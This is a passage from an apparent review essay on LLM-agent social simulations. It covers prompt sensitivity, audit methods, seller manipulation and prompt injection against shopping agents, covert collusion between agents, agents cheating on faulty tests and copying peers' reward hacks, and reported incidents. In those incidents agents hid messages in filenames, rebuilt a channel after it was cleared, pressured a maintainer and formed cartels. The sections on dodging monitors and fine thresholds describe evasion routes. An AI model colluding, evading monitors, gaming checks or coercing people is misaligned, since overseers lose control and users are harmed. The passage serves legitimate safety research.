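The study's second experiment simulates a social network in which 100 agents discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Each agent has a fixed stance from −2 (strongly opposed) to 2 (strongly in favour). In each of 15 rounds, some agents become active, see up to five recent posts from their neighbours, and then post, repost, reply or stay silent. Ye and colleagues wanted to know how far the agents would form an echo chamber, interacting mostly with others who share their stance.

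They again wrote the persona in two ways, as bullet points with a numerical stance and as prose with the stance in words. With GPT-5.2, an agent took the same kind of action under both versions 99.7 per cent of the time, but chose the same agent to reply to or repost only 55.1 per cent of the time. Comparing only the kinds of action would have shown almost no effect from the wording.

The 55.1 per cent figure somewhat exaggerates the disagreement because the measure counts a pair of decisions without any target as a disagreement. There are no posts to reply to in the first round, so even identical runs would reach only about 93 per cent agreement. There is also no baseline showing how much two runs with the same persona differ.

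The direction of the change is stronger evidence. When personas were written in prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose targets with a different stance 5.15 points more often (interval 4.22 to 6.07). Stance assortativity, which is 0 when groups mix as chance would predict and 1 when all interaction stays within groups, ended 0.194 lower. Raising each agent's chance of being active from 0.3 to 0.5 changed assortativity by 0.068, about a third as much.

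Prose also weakened the echo chamber with Gemini, but only slightly. With DeepSeek (here the newer V4 Flash), prose raised the share of interactions within stance groups by 7 points but did not significantly change assortativity. The two measures can differ because assortativity corrects for how much attention each group receives overall, so whether prose strengthens DeepSeek's echo chamber depends on the measure.

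### Knowing about a virus and learning about it

Not every change of wording has a large effect. Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, changed single phrases in the prompts for a simulated epidemic. Each day, ChatGPT decides whether each of 100 townspeople stays at home, based on the person's traits, health and the latest number of cases. Anyone who goes out meets five others and may catch or spread the virus.

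Replacing "knows about" the virus with "is aware of" it made no significant difference. Nor did the agents' names, whether all 100 had women's names or half were called Jose and half Maria. But replacing "knows" with "learns" cut the share of people going out by about 10 percentage points at any level of infection. If 1 per cent of the town had caught the virus the day before, about 69 per cent of people would go out with "knows" and 59 per cent with "learns", according to the fitted curve.

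The researchers had expected this, since someone who has only just learned of a virus may be more cautious. They also expected agents with savings to stay at home more, but those agents went out about 9 points more. The new sentence changed more than the agent's finances, because it describes someone who goes to work despite having enough savings, which suggests a person who likes working.

The study ran each version only five times and treated every simulated day as an independent observation, which weakens its two positive findings more than its null results. However, the null result for synonyms comes from a single pair of very similar phrases. The study appeared in 2026 but gives running costs for June 2023, so it probably used a much older model than those in the Prisoner's Dilemma simulations.

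### TRAILS and the audit card

Ye and colleagues' Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations (TRAILS) sorts the choices behind a simulation into 13 dimensions. It distinguishes changes that alter the situation an agent faces, such as replacing "knows" with "learns", from changes that are supposed to alter nothing, such as turning bullets into prose.

| Branch | What varies |
|---|---|
| Representation | Format; order and placement of instructions; wording and labels; presentation of the history; order of otherwise matched interactions |
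| Design, agents | Model; persona's content; beliefs and reasoning; memory |
| Design, interaction | Who can do what and when; type and timing of any intervention |
| Design, system | Network and institutions; size and make-up of the population |

Even two options per dimension would make 8,192 combinations, too many to test in full. TRAILS leaves out the choice of outcome measure, so it would not prompt anyone to check whether DeepSeek's echo chamber looks different under another measure.

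The Social Simulation Audit Card applies the taxonomy to a particular claim in five steps:

1. State the claim and what must stay true for it to survive.
2. Classify each change as representation or design, and decide whether it is relevant to the context, meaning that it has a counterpart in human behaviour or social theory.
3. Before seeing results, register the changes, the number of runs and the criterion for success.
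4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect.
5. Give a verdict and state the conditions it covers.

A claim is *robust* if it holds under every change tested and the tests have enough coverage and precision. It is *scope-limited* if it holds only under some relevant conditions, and *implementation-sensitive* if an irrelevant change, such as a new layout, substantially alters the conclusion. A claim is *inconclusive* if the evidence is too weak to decide.

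In the team's own audits, the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably was implementation-sensitive. The claim that its social network produces an echo chamber was inconclusive, because the audit had no criterion for when an echo chamber exists. The third step is for researchers to set such a criterion in advance.

Which settings count as relevant is also open to dispute. The team classifies an agent's chance of being active and the size of its feed as irrelevant to the echo-chamber claim, but people differ in how often they use social media, and platforms choose how many posts to show. Classifying such a setting as relevant could change the verdict from implementation-sensitive to scope-limited, even though the results would be the same.

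### An audit of a sanctioning rule

In an invented version of the fishery case, the twenty skippers are LLM agents. A team claims that suspending offenders for a season reduces the share of skippers who overfish by at least 20 percentage points. The team counts the claim as preserved if the 95 per cent interval for the reduction lies entirely at or above 20 points, and as failed if it lies entirely below.

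The team classifies the persona's layout and the position of the rule in the prompt as irrelevant, and the chance of an audit as relevant. It makes 30 runs with suspensions and 30 without for each condition, and gets these results:

| Condition | Overfishing without suspensions | With suspensions | Reduction in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: list persona, 30% audit chance | 60% | 25% | 35 (28 to 42) |
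| Paragraph persona | 45% | 14% | 31 (24 to 38) |
| Rule placed earlier in the prompt | 58% | 26% | 32 (25 to 39) |
| 10% audit chance | 62% | 51% | 11 (4 to 18) |

The verdict is scope-limited because the claim holds at an audit chance of 30 per cent but not at 10. The paragraph persona lowers overfishing by 15 points even without suspensions, but the claim is about what the rule adds, so this doesn't refute it. If the rule had lowered overfishing by 5 points with the paragraph persona, with an interval from −2 to 12, the verdict would have been implementation-sensitive. With an interval from 12 to 38, it would have been inconclusive.

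Whether the choice of model matters depends on the claim. A result about people should hold when the model changes, but a company that plans to let these agents manage fishing quotas may need a result only for the model those agents use.

### How much can such simulations support?

Researchers disagree about whether problems like these are temporary or a reason to distrust the method. Larooij and Törnberg regard validation as its central challenge. In an earlier version of their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), they argue that language models may make the old difficulties of simulation worse. Models are opaque and often stereotype the groups they are supposed to represent, and an agent may recall events that never happened to it. A model may also repeat its training text instead of responding to the simulation. This is especially likely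 with the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the standard prompt names the game and models were trained on many texts about it.

Anthis and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They argue that the main obstacles, such as too little diversity among agents and a tendency to please the user, are tractable. They think researchers can already use these simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, and that wider use may follow as models improve.

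The two sides disagree less about using simulations for exploration than about using them as evidence for policy. Wu and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that researchers should limit their claims to qualitative, group-level patterns when agents vary too little. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* accepts exploratory use only if a pattern survives new seeds, paraphrased prompts and a change of model, a test that the high cooperation of GPT-5.2 would fail.

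The persona experiments show that sensitivity to wording can be measured, which supports the view that the problem is tractable. But the four models responded so differently that a successful audit of one is little evidence about another, and researchers would have to repeat the work whenever they changed models. The sceptics currently have the better case on claims about safety rules, because most of these simulations lack the kind of evidence such claims need.

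### Thirty simulated months and thirty real ones

A simulation can also give stable results that are wrong. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, simulated the technology forum of Voat, a defunct discussion site similar to Reddit. They ran the simulation 30 times for 30 days each and compared the runs with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum. The agents used Dolphin Mistral 24B, a model without the usual safety restrictions, because ordinary models tend to be too polite for such a forum.

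| Measure | Simulation: mean (standard deviation) | Voat: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Threads | 593 (32) | 569 (146) |
| Comments | 904 (46) | 733 (263) |
| Users | 610 (30) | 591 (170) |
| Daily active users | 37.3 (1.4) | 32.7 (9.8) |
| Share of connected users in the core | 19.6% (2.1) | 5.1% (1.9) |

The close match in the numbers of threads and users is less impressive than it looks, because the team had set the population's size and turnover, and how often agents post, using other periods from the same forum. For daily active users, the team counts overlapping 99 per cent confidence intervals as agreement, but comparing the means directly gives a p-value of about 0.016, which many researchers would call a significant difference.

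The core is a small group of users with many links to one another and to everyone else. In the simulation it was almost four times as large as in the real forum, and its size varied little across the 30 runs. The numbers of threads, comments and users also varied much less between runs than between real months, partly because every run began with the same settings while the real forum grew and shrank.

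Averages can also hide errors. The team scored each text's toxicity from 0 to 1. The overall averages were fairly close, at 0.143 in the simulation and 0.119 on Voat. But simulated opening posts were more toxic than real ones, averaging 0.116 against 0.031, and simulated comments were less toxic, averaging 0.161 against 0.189.

In a separate ten-day test, neutral personas cut average toxicity by 47 per cent. Removing only the agents' politics had a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. The test's starting toxicity was 0.459, more than three times that of the main runs, so the 47 per cent reduction may not apply to them.

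Tomašević and colleagues attribute the oversized core partly to the agents' lack of memory, which makes lasting exchanges between two users less likely. The simulation also has too few very active users. In a typical month, the busiest 1 per cent of users started 30 per cent of the threads on Voat but only 5 per cent in the simulation. A moderator who used the simulation to test a posting limit on the busiest users could therefore badly underestimate how much of the real forum it would affect, even if all 30 runs produced the same result.

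## Manipulation and collusion in simulated markets of LLM agents

Sellers in a market write some of what buyers read, whereas in the persona experiments researchers wrote everything the agents read. Sellers can gain by using what they write to manipulate buyers, or by colluding to compete less with one another. Researchers have tested both attacks in simulations where language models trade.

### A market with an agent on each side

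*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source market built at Microsoft. Each customer has an LLM agent that shops for them, and each business has one that responds on its behalf. An agent registers and then queries the market for the actions it allows. Customer agents can search and pay, business agents can make offers, and both can send messages and fetch new ones. The team simulated markets for contractors and Mexican restaurants, with either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, and ran each condition five times.

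Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The customer's gain from a purchase is

utility = value × fit − price

where the value is twice the average price of the items, and the fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose the items cost 20 dollars on average, so that the value is 40. A restaurant that offers everything for 18 dollars gives a utility of 22. One that charges 15 but has no outdoor seating gives −15, because the customer has paid for a meal that doesn't count.

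When the market showed each shopper the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. They did less well with an ordinary keyword search. Lengthening the list of results from three to 100 cut total utility by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

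### Fake credentials and planted instructions

In the manipulation tests, a business could put false or hostile text in its own description. Bansal and colleagues compared five tactics with an honest control: invented credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, and two strengths of prompt injection (text that imitates an instruction from the system's operator). They counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulator.

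Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all five manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although the stronger prompt injection drew an average of 1.6 payments from Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments. The two small models also paid more to businesses that made up credentials or popularity.

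A model can score well on this measure by failing to complete purchases. Qwen3-14B paid manipulators very little because it completed few payments to anyone. Dividing payments to manipulators by all completed payments would remove this advantage, but the result for Qwen3-14B would rest on few purchases.

The team describes its markets as static, with no agent learning from earlier outcomes, so sellers did not improve false claims that had failed. Sonnet 4.5 therefore resisted a particular set of texts, which is a weaker result than resisting a seller who keeps rewriting them. Testing a range of models in two types of business makes the comparison between models more convincing, but the sellers in both markets used the same tactics.

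### The first offer wins

A seller may not need to lie to win sales if it makes the first offer. In simulations by Bansal and colleagues, the first offer won between 60 and 100 per cent of sales with every model, while the third often won none. They estimated that speed gave sellers a ten- to thirty-fold advantage over quality.

That ratio depends on few purchases. The reported percentages, such as 60 and 13.3, are consistent with 15 purchases per condition (three in each of five runs). If the third offer gets only one of those 15 sales, a second would halve the ratio. In the least biased case, GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, the ratio was 4.5. The preference for early offers is too consistent across models to be luck, but its size is uncertain.

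It is also unclear how much customers lose by taking the first offer. In a related test of whether shoppers favour businesses near the top of the search results, the three businesses were identical. If the offers in the speed test were identical too, taking the first one was sensible, since waiting could not have brought a better deal. A test of harm would need to make the later offer cheaper. Longer search results led to losses, which suggests that shoppers do miss better deals, but the losses could have other causes, such as the extra text a model has to read.

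If the habit is harmful, the market's designer could hold all offers until a deadline and then show them together in random order. Businesses would no longer gain by answering a second sooner. The team did not test this rule, though its simulation would make the comparison easy.

### Dividing a market without talking

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied collusion between sellers. Their simulation uses Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to sell and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms sell one product that costs each of them 40 dollars a unit to make, and the price is

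price = 100 − (total output / 2)

If one firm sells 40 units, the other earns (40 − q/2) × q from selling q units, which is highest at q = 40. When both sell 40, neither can gain by changing its own output. Economists call this the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. The price is 60 and each firm earns 800. If both cut back to 30 units, the price rises to 70 and each earns 900. But either firm could then earn 1,012.50 by selling 45, so the arrangement lasts only if both keep to 30.

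Two firms that sell the same two products can collude by each selling only one. In the simulation, each firm makes one product for 40 dollars a unit and the other for 50, and the product that is cheaper for one firm to make is more expensive for its competitor. At equilibrium, each firm sells 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other, and earns 1,444 dollars a round. If each firm sells 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, each earns 1,800 dollars a round and the price of both products rises from 63.3 to 70 dollars.

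The firms cannot message each other, but they see past prices, quantities and profits, and keep notes from round to round. An earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues found that LLM firms in this position divide the market without being told to.

### Three sets of rules

The researchers compared a market without rules, a market where the prompt prohibited collusion and market division, and a market with enforcement. In the third, a public file called a governance graph lists each firm's possible states (active, warned, fined or suspended) and the permitted moves between them, including ways back to good standing. One program checks the market's public records for signs of collusion, and another applies the penalties. Fines start at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rise to 75 and then 100 per cent.

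As in the fishery, the expected penalty has to match the gain from breaking the rule to deter a firm. Dividing the market gains each firm 356 dollars a round. A 35 per cent fine on a profit of 1,800 dollars is 630 dollars, so in a simple one-round calculation the firm has to expect at least a 56 per cent chance of being fined. If the fine is 75 per cent of profit, a 26 per cent chance is enough.

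The study covered three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash), each playing against itself and against the other two. Each of these six configurations had 15 runs under each set of rules, for a total of 90 runs per set. The main measure is a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Rule in the prompt | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
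| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean tier, GPT-5 Mini against itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Mean tier, Grok-4 Fast against itself | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six configurations, and the overall difference is far too large to be due to chance. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that enforced consequences can constrain agents under pressure to make a profit, but a written prohibition does not.

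The first half of that conclusion is weaker than the second, because the team tried only one written prohibition. The tier fell with Grok and rose with GPT-5 Mini, and the persona experiments showed that a change of layout can change the results a lot. For the enforced rules, the team screened several candidate versions, dropped those that failed to reduce severe collusion and settled on the best one before collecting the final data. That procedure is sound, but the team should have used it for the written prohibition too.

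The comparison also does not show that the fines caused the effect. Under enforcement, each firm received a notice every round with its current status and advice to diversify across products, while firms with the written rule got the same text every round. A fourth condition, with the notices but no fines, would show how much of the effect comes from timely advice.

### A severe tier with low prices

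The tier depends on two quantities. One is concentration, the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 for an equal split and 1 for a monopoly. The other is specialisation, the standard deviation of a firm's output across products divided by its mean. For two products it runs from 0 to 1. The researchers express each as an excess over the equilibrium:

excess = (observed − equilibrium) / equilibrium

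Collusion counts as severe if, for example, excess concentration is above 0.8 or excess specialisation is above 1.5. Neither measure includes price, so the tier can be a very poor guide to what buyers pay. Here are four possible outcomes in the two-product market, with the tier each would receive.

| Each firm's output (cheap product / expensive product) | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
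| 46.7 / 26.7, the equilibrium | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| 60 / 0, complete division | 70.0 | 1,800 | 4 |
| 80 / 5, division with high output | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |
| 38.2 / 21.8, equilibrium output cut by 18% | 70.0 | 1,582 | 0 |

The firms in Lin and colleagues' experiment often settled near the third row. That row counts as severe collusion, even though buyers pay less than at equilibrium. In the fourth row, both firms restrict output and charge the monopoly price, but market shares and specialisation don't change, so the tier records no collusion.

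The reported profits suggest that something like the third row happened here too. The paper reports a "profit excess" of 26.63 for the firms without rules. That figure, and those for the other two conditions, match the profit of a whole run divided by the equilibrium profit of a single round (2,889 for the two firms together), minus one. The comparison should have used the same number of rounds for both profits. If a run lasted 50 rounds, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the two firms together earned about 1,600 a round, little more than half the equilibrium profit. If it lasted 30, they earned 2,661 a round, still below equilibrium. The firms divided the products, but they probably sold too much to profit from it. Average prices would show whether this explanation is right.

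The measure is also easy to game because the enforcement program monitors the same two quantities that determine the tier, so a firm that learns to avoid fines will improve its tier whether or not buyers benefit. Firms can qualify for relief when concentration is at or below 0.65, and under enforcement concentration averaged about 0.63. The firms may have stayed just within the limit, as SWARM's threshold dancers did, but the average isn't enough to tell.

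These firms could adapt to the rules and had reason to, since they read the notices and had profit as a goal. But nobody told them to look for loopholes. A red team could try the loophole in the fourth row of the table. The firms would have to cut output together gradually, because the enforcement program might detect a sudden joint cut. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds and recommend testing for it.

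### Measuring collusion by regret

Another approach is to ask whether the colluders did better than everyone else. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, do this for teams that are supposed to cooperate on tasks such as scheduling meetings, moving patients and supplies between hospital departments, or sharing out software work. Their measure starts from regret:

regret = best reward the agent could have had by changing only its own choice − actual reward

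The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. A positive figure means that the outsiders missed more of the gains available to them.

Suppose four agents each pick one of five jobs, worth 10, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and anyone who picks a job already taken is penalized. Two colluders take the jobs worth 10 and 8. They mislead the two outsiders into taking the jobs worth 2 and 1, which leaves the job worth 4 undone. The outsiders' regrets are 4 − 2 = 2 and 4 − 1 = 3, the colluders' are zero, and the coalition advantage is 2.5.

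But if the colluders agree to take the two best jobs and leave the others alone, the outsiders take the jobs worth 4 and 2. Neither outsider could have done better with the jobs that were left, so everyone's regret is zero and so is the coalition advantage, although the colluders have 18 of the 24 points. The measure detects colluders who lead others into mistakes, but it can miss those who only take the best jobs first. Nakamura and colleagues also track the team's total reward, but this wouldn't reveal the collusion either, because the team has still done the four most valuable jobs.

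In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a private channel but did not tell them to collude, then compared the results with those from the same tasks without the channel. They tested 19 models with ten seeds each. A language model also scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The private channel raised this score by 0.51 on average (95 per cent interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised the coalition advantage by 0.31 (interval −0.52 to 1.19), so there is no clear sign that the pair gained anything.

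The abstract nevertheless says that most models showed a tendency to collude. The coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but if a rise and a fall were equally likely for each model, 11 or more would show a rise about a third of the time. A follow-up with 50 seeds found a significant rise for GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers had picked that model because its effect looked large in the first round, and they rightly call the result exploratory.

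The higher message scores are hard to interpret too. In one example, an agent tells its partner which job it wants and suggests avoiding duplicates, which is what a good colleague would do. The pair also had an extra channel, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more communication. Giving the same two agents a second channel that everyone can read would help separate them.

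When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the coalition advantage rose in 15 of 19 models, a result unlikely to be due to chance. In a test with the model Kimi K2, more aggressive instructions to deceive and manipulate worked less well than this simple one. In the hospital task, coalitions were more effective if they included the agent that controlled shared supplies.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested a defence in which a monitor read the private channel and announced any collusion on the public one. The coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 paired runs (95 per cent interval for the drop, 0.71 to 6.06). The colluders had only one task to react, so the result doesn't show what they would do after learning that the monitor reads their messages. They might switch to a code or a channel the monitor doesn't know about.

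This study varied models and prompts the most of the three. Besides the 19 models, it used several instructions for the colluders, three sets of scoring instructions and more than one scoring model. Scores from a smaller model showed less collusion in the same experiment, so scores from different models aren't comparable.

### Letting a model write the scenarios

In all three studies, people chose the attacks. *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* hands the job to a language model. *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) describes a society of 100 agents with jobs such as finance, health and sport, and a loop that runs 100 times per experiment:

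1. Pick one or more agents at random.
2. Have an attacking model write a scenario for them.
3. Let the agents act, with another model deciding whose turn it is.
4. Have several models judge each agent from −2 (catastrophic harm) to 2 (very helpful), and keep the worst score.
5. Summarise each agent's weaknesses for the attacking model to use next time.

The attacker worked either from its basic instructions alone or with lists of past scenarios. In one version, the attacker had to write more scenarios like those that had succeeded and fewer like those that had failed. This raised the share of scenarios with at least one unsafe agent in seven of eight comparisons. With DeepSeek R1 attacking, for example, the share rose from 50 to 70 per cent against Amazon's Nova Pro and from 47 to 66 per cent against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

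A safety ranking based on one attacker may not hold for another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the safest of the four target models against both attackers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the least safe when Nova Lite wrote the scenarios, and a Mistral model was the least safe when DeepSeek R1 wrote them.

The paper also reports that scenarios with several agents always exposed more failures than scenarios with one, and suggests that interaction makes agents less safe. But scenarios with more agents would fail more often even without interaction, because one unsafe agent is enough to fail the whole scenario. If each agent misbehaves 20 per cent of the time whatever the others do, a scenario with three agents fails about 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³). Comparing the failure rate per agent would remove this effect.

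An attacker that learns from success may also keep repeating similar attacks. Nova Lite's scenarios became more alike when it had access to past ones. *AgenticRed* (2026) evolves whole attack systems instead of scenarios, and its search also kept returning to a few techniques. The number of successful attacks can therefore rise while the number of different weaknesses found stays the same. Unlike the search for near collisions, these methods also don't estimate how likely each failure is.

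A model that invents new scenarios may also change what counts as failing. *OpenART* (2026) addresses this by giving each scenario a harmless task and a hidden definition of safe behaviour. The surroundings evolve, but the task and the definition keep their meaning.

### Evolving the team instead of the attack

A team of agents may be vulnerable because of how it is put together. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) uses an evolutionary search over scaffolds, the programs that connect language models into a working system. The search generates new scaffolds, tests them for capability and safety, and builds on the better ones. In "blue" mode it looks for scaffolds that are both capable and safe, and in "red" mode it looks for capable ones that are easy to attack.

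Blue mode raised scores on safety benchmarks by 79.4 per cent on average, without lowering ability. Red mode produced vulnerable scaffolds while ability improved, so a developer who selected only for ability might not notice the weakness. The percentage doesn't show how safe the final systems were, since a rise from 10 to 18 points and one from 50 to 90 are both 80 per cent. Any search that selects for a benchmark score may also find designs that work better on the benchmark than in real use, so the chosen scaffold needs new tests.

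The equivalent for a market would be to search over its rules. One program could vary when offers appear, how many results a shopper sees and what triggers a fine, while a second searched for the most profitable way to cheat under each set of rules.

### What happened outside the simulations

Researchers can use real incidents to check whether these attacks are the right ones to simulate. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) reviews three incidents for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems.

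In one incident, OpenAI's agents broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents had used filenames in an internal software store as a hidden message board, and some reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing so. In another, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and separate copies of the model coordinated through public code repositories. In a third, a hacking group had Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents then carried out.

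| Behaviour in the incidents | Closest simulated attack | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Agents coordinate in secret | Private channel in *Colosseum* | The researchers supplied the channel |
| Agents follow misbehaving peers | None | No study measured this influence |
| An agent puts pressure on a person | False claims by sellers in *Magentic Marketplace* | The targets were agents |
| Agents each do a harmless-looking part of a harmful task | None | No study split a harmful task this way |

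The simulations do better on cartels. Anderson reports that Claude lied, threatened competitors and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8. The firms in *Institutional AI* could not talk to each other, so they could divide a market but not negotiate a cartel. The paper's enforcement program might work less well against firms that can agree in advance how to stay under its thresholds.

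Three incidents can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. They also happened in an evaluation for which OpenAI had switched off its monitoring and used models with fewer safeguards against hacking. Anderson adds that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, which makes it hard to tell how much the group changed them.

The message board also shows that tests of monitoring leave out the task of finding the channel. OpenAI cleared the first board without recognizing it as a message board, and the agents later rebuilt it. The monitor in *Colosseum* reads a channel that the researchers created, so it never has to find one. A more realistic test would give agents a shared file store but no private channel, count how often they use the store as one, and then delete any channel they make to see whether they build another.

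## Cheating that spreads between agents, and how to count the evidence

None of the market simulations measured how much agents copy misbehaving peers. Vaid (2026) measured this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 software-writing agents across six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it.

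### A test that only a cheat can pass

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Suppose a function should add two numbers, and the faulty test expects 2 and 3 to give 6. An honest agent submits ordinary addition and fails the test, or reports that the test is wrong. A cheating agent adds a line that returns 6 whenever the inputs are 2 and 3. The instructions forbade this. Researchers call it reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

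Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 that worked for three rounds. From the second round on, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Code that had passed the visible tests was labelled "accepted", and the rest was labelled "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

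Those two percentages come from live teams, so Vaid did not decide who saw a cheat. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. If agents had been equally likely to cheat on every problem, only about one 16-agent team in 600 would have finished that round without a cheat (0.67¹⁶ ≈ 0.0016). So the agents who saw only honest work were probably working on problems where few would have cheated anyway.

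Later experiments avoid this difficulty by planting the record. Each agent is a fresh copy of the model with no history, and the experimenter chooses what it sees. In one experiment, the record contained zero to three accepted cheats, with 78 agents per condition.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

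For gpt-5.6-luna, a single accepted cheat raised cheating by 52 points, compared with 90 points in the live teams. The high starting rate seems to come from one sentence in the instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that sentence, with no cheat in view, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without the sentence.

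Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or other set-ups. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that reward hacking passes from one coding agent to another. Vaid notes that in that paper's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

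### Rejecting the cheat

A natural rule for such a team is to check the work and label cheats as rejected. Vaid tested this by showing agents the same code under different labels. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

How strong that effect looks depends on the measure. The odds of cheating, meaning the number of agents who cheat divided by the number who don't, fell from 24 to about 2.1, a factor of 11. Across several experiments, Vaid reports an odds ratio of 22 between accepted cheats and those that were rejected, reversed or unlabelled. But two thirds of the agents still cheated, which would matter more to someone running the team. A rejected entry still contains code that passes the faulty test, which no honest solution can do, so agents may copy it whatever its label.

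Vaid also had an AI reviewer read each submission. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them also cheated (59 of 172). This experiment had no comparison group with an empty record. Since the cheating rate among agents who saw no cheat ranged from zero to 44 per cent in the other experiments, it's hard to say how much of the 34 per cent came from seeing the rejected code. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record works better than labelling them.

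Warnings from honest agents worked well, but only if the system had not yet accepted the cheat. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled and 82 per cent when it was accepted. Agents could also carry the habit into a new task. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent if it had not.

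### Forty-four per cent against two

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest, leaving 191 live agents. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent.

This comparison resembles the one between planted records, but Vaid did not choose which agents would have cheating neighbours, apart from those next to the planted cheater. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) showed that in data on existing networks, influence is generally mixed up with homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017)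 adds shared surroundings as another cause of similarity. For example, two friends may both gain weight because the only grocery shop in their neighbourhood has closed.

Homophily is not a problem here, because the agents are copies of one model and did not choose their neighbours. Shared surroundings are. Suppose nobody influences anybody, but one network has a tempting problem on which 30 per cent cheat at random, and an equally large network has a problem on which nobody does. In the first, 88 per cent of agents have at least one cheating neighbour among their six (1 − 0.7⁶). Pooling the two networks gives

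- a cheating rate of 30 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour
- a cheating rate of 3 per cent among agents without one

although nothing has spread. Vaid's networks did differ in this way. On one of the two problems, cheating rose from round to round. On the other, nobody cheated at all. Comparing agents only within the same problem, round and warning condition would remove much of this distortion.

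The first round after the planted cheat also suggests that agents were doing more than copying. In the networks where the honest agents stayed silent, 11 per cent of live agents cheated in that round. The counts in the paper imply four such networks, which puts the number who cheated at about 84. The four planted cheaters had at most 24 neighbours between them, so most of the 84 had not seen the planted cheat. Seeing honest teammates fail may have prompted them to cheat. In a follow-up experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none who saw an empty record.

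The planted records show that seeing a cheat makes an agent more likely to cheat, so some of the spread through the networks was probably real. How much is unclear, because every network contained a planted cheater. Running the same networks with an honest agent in that position would show how widely agents cheat without a planted cheater.

### What preregistration rules out

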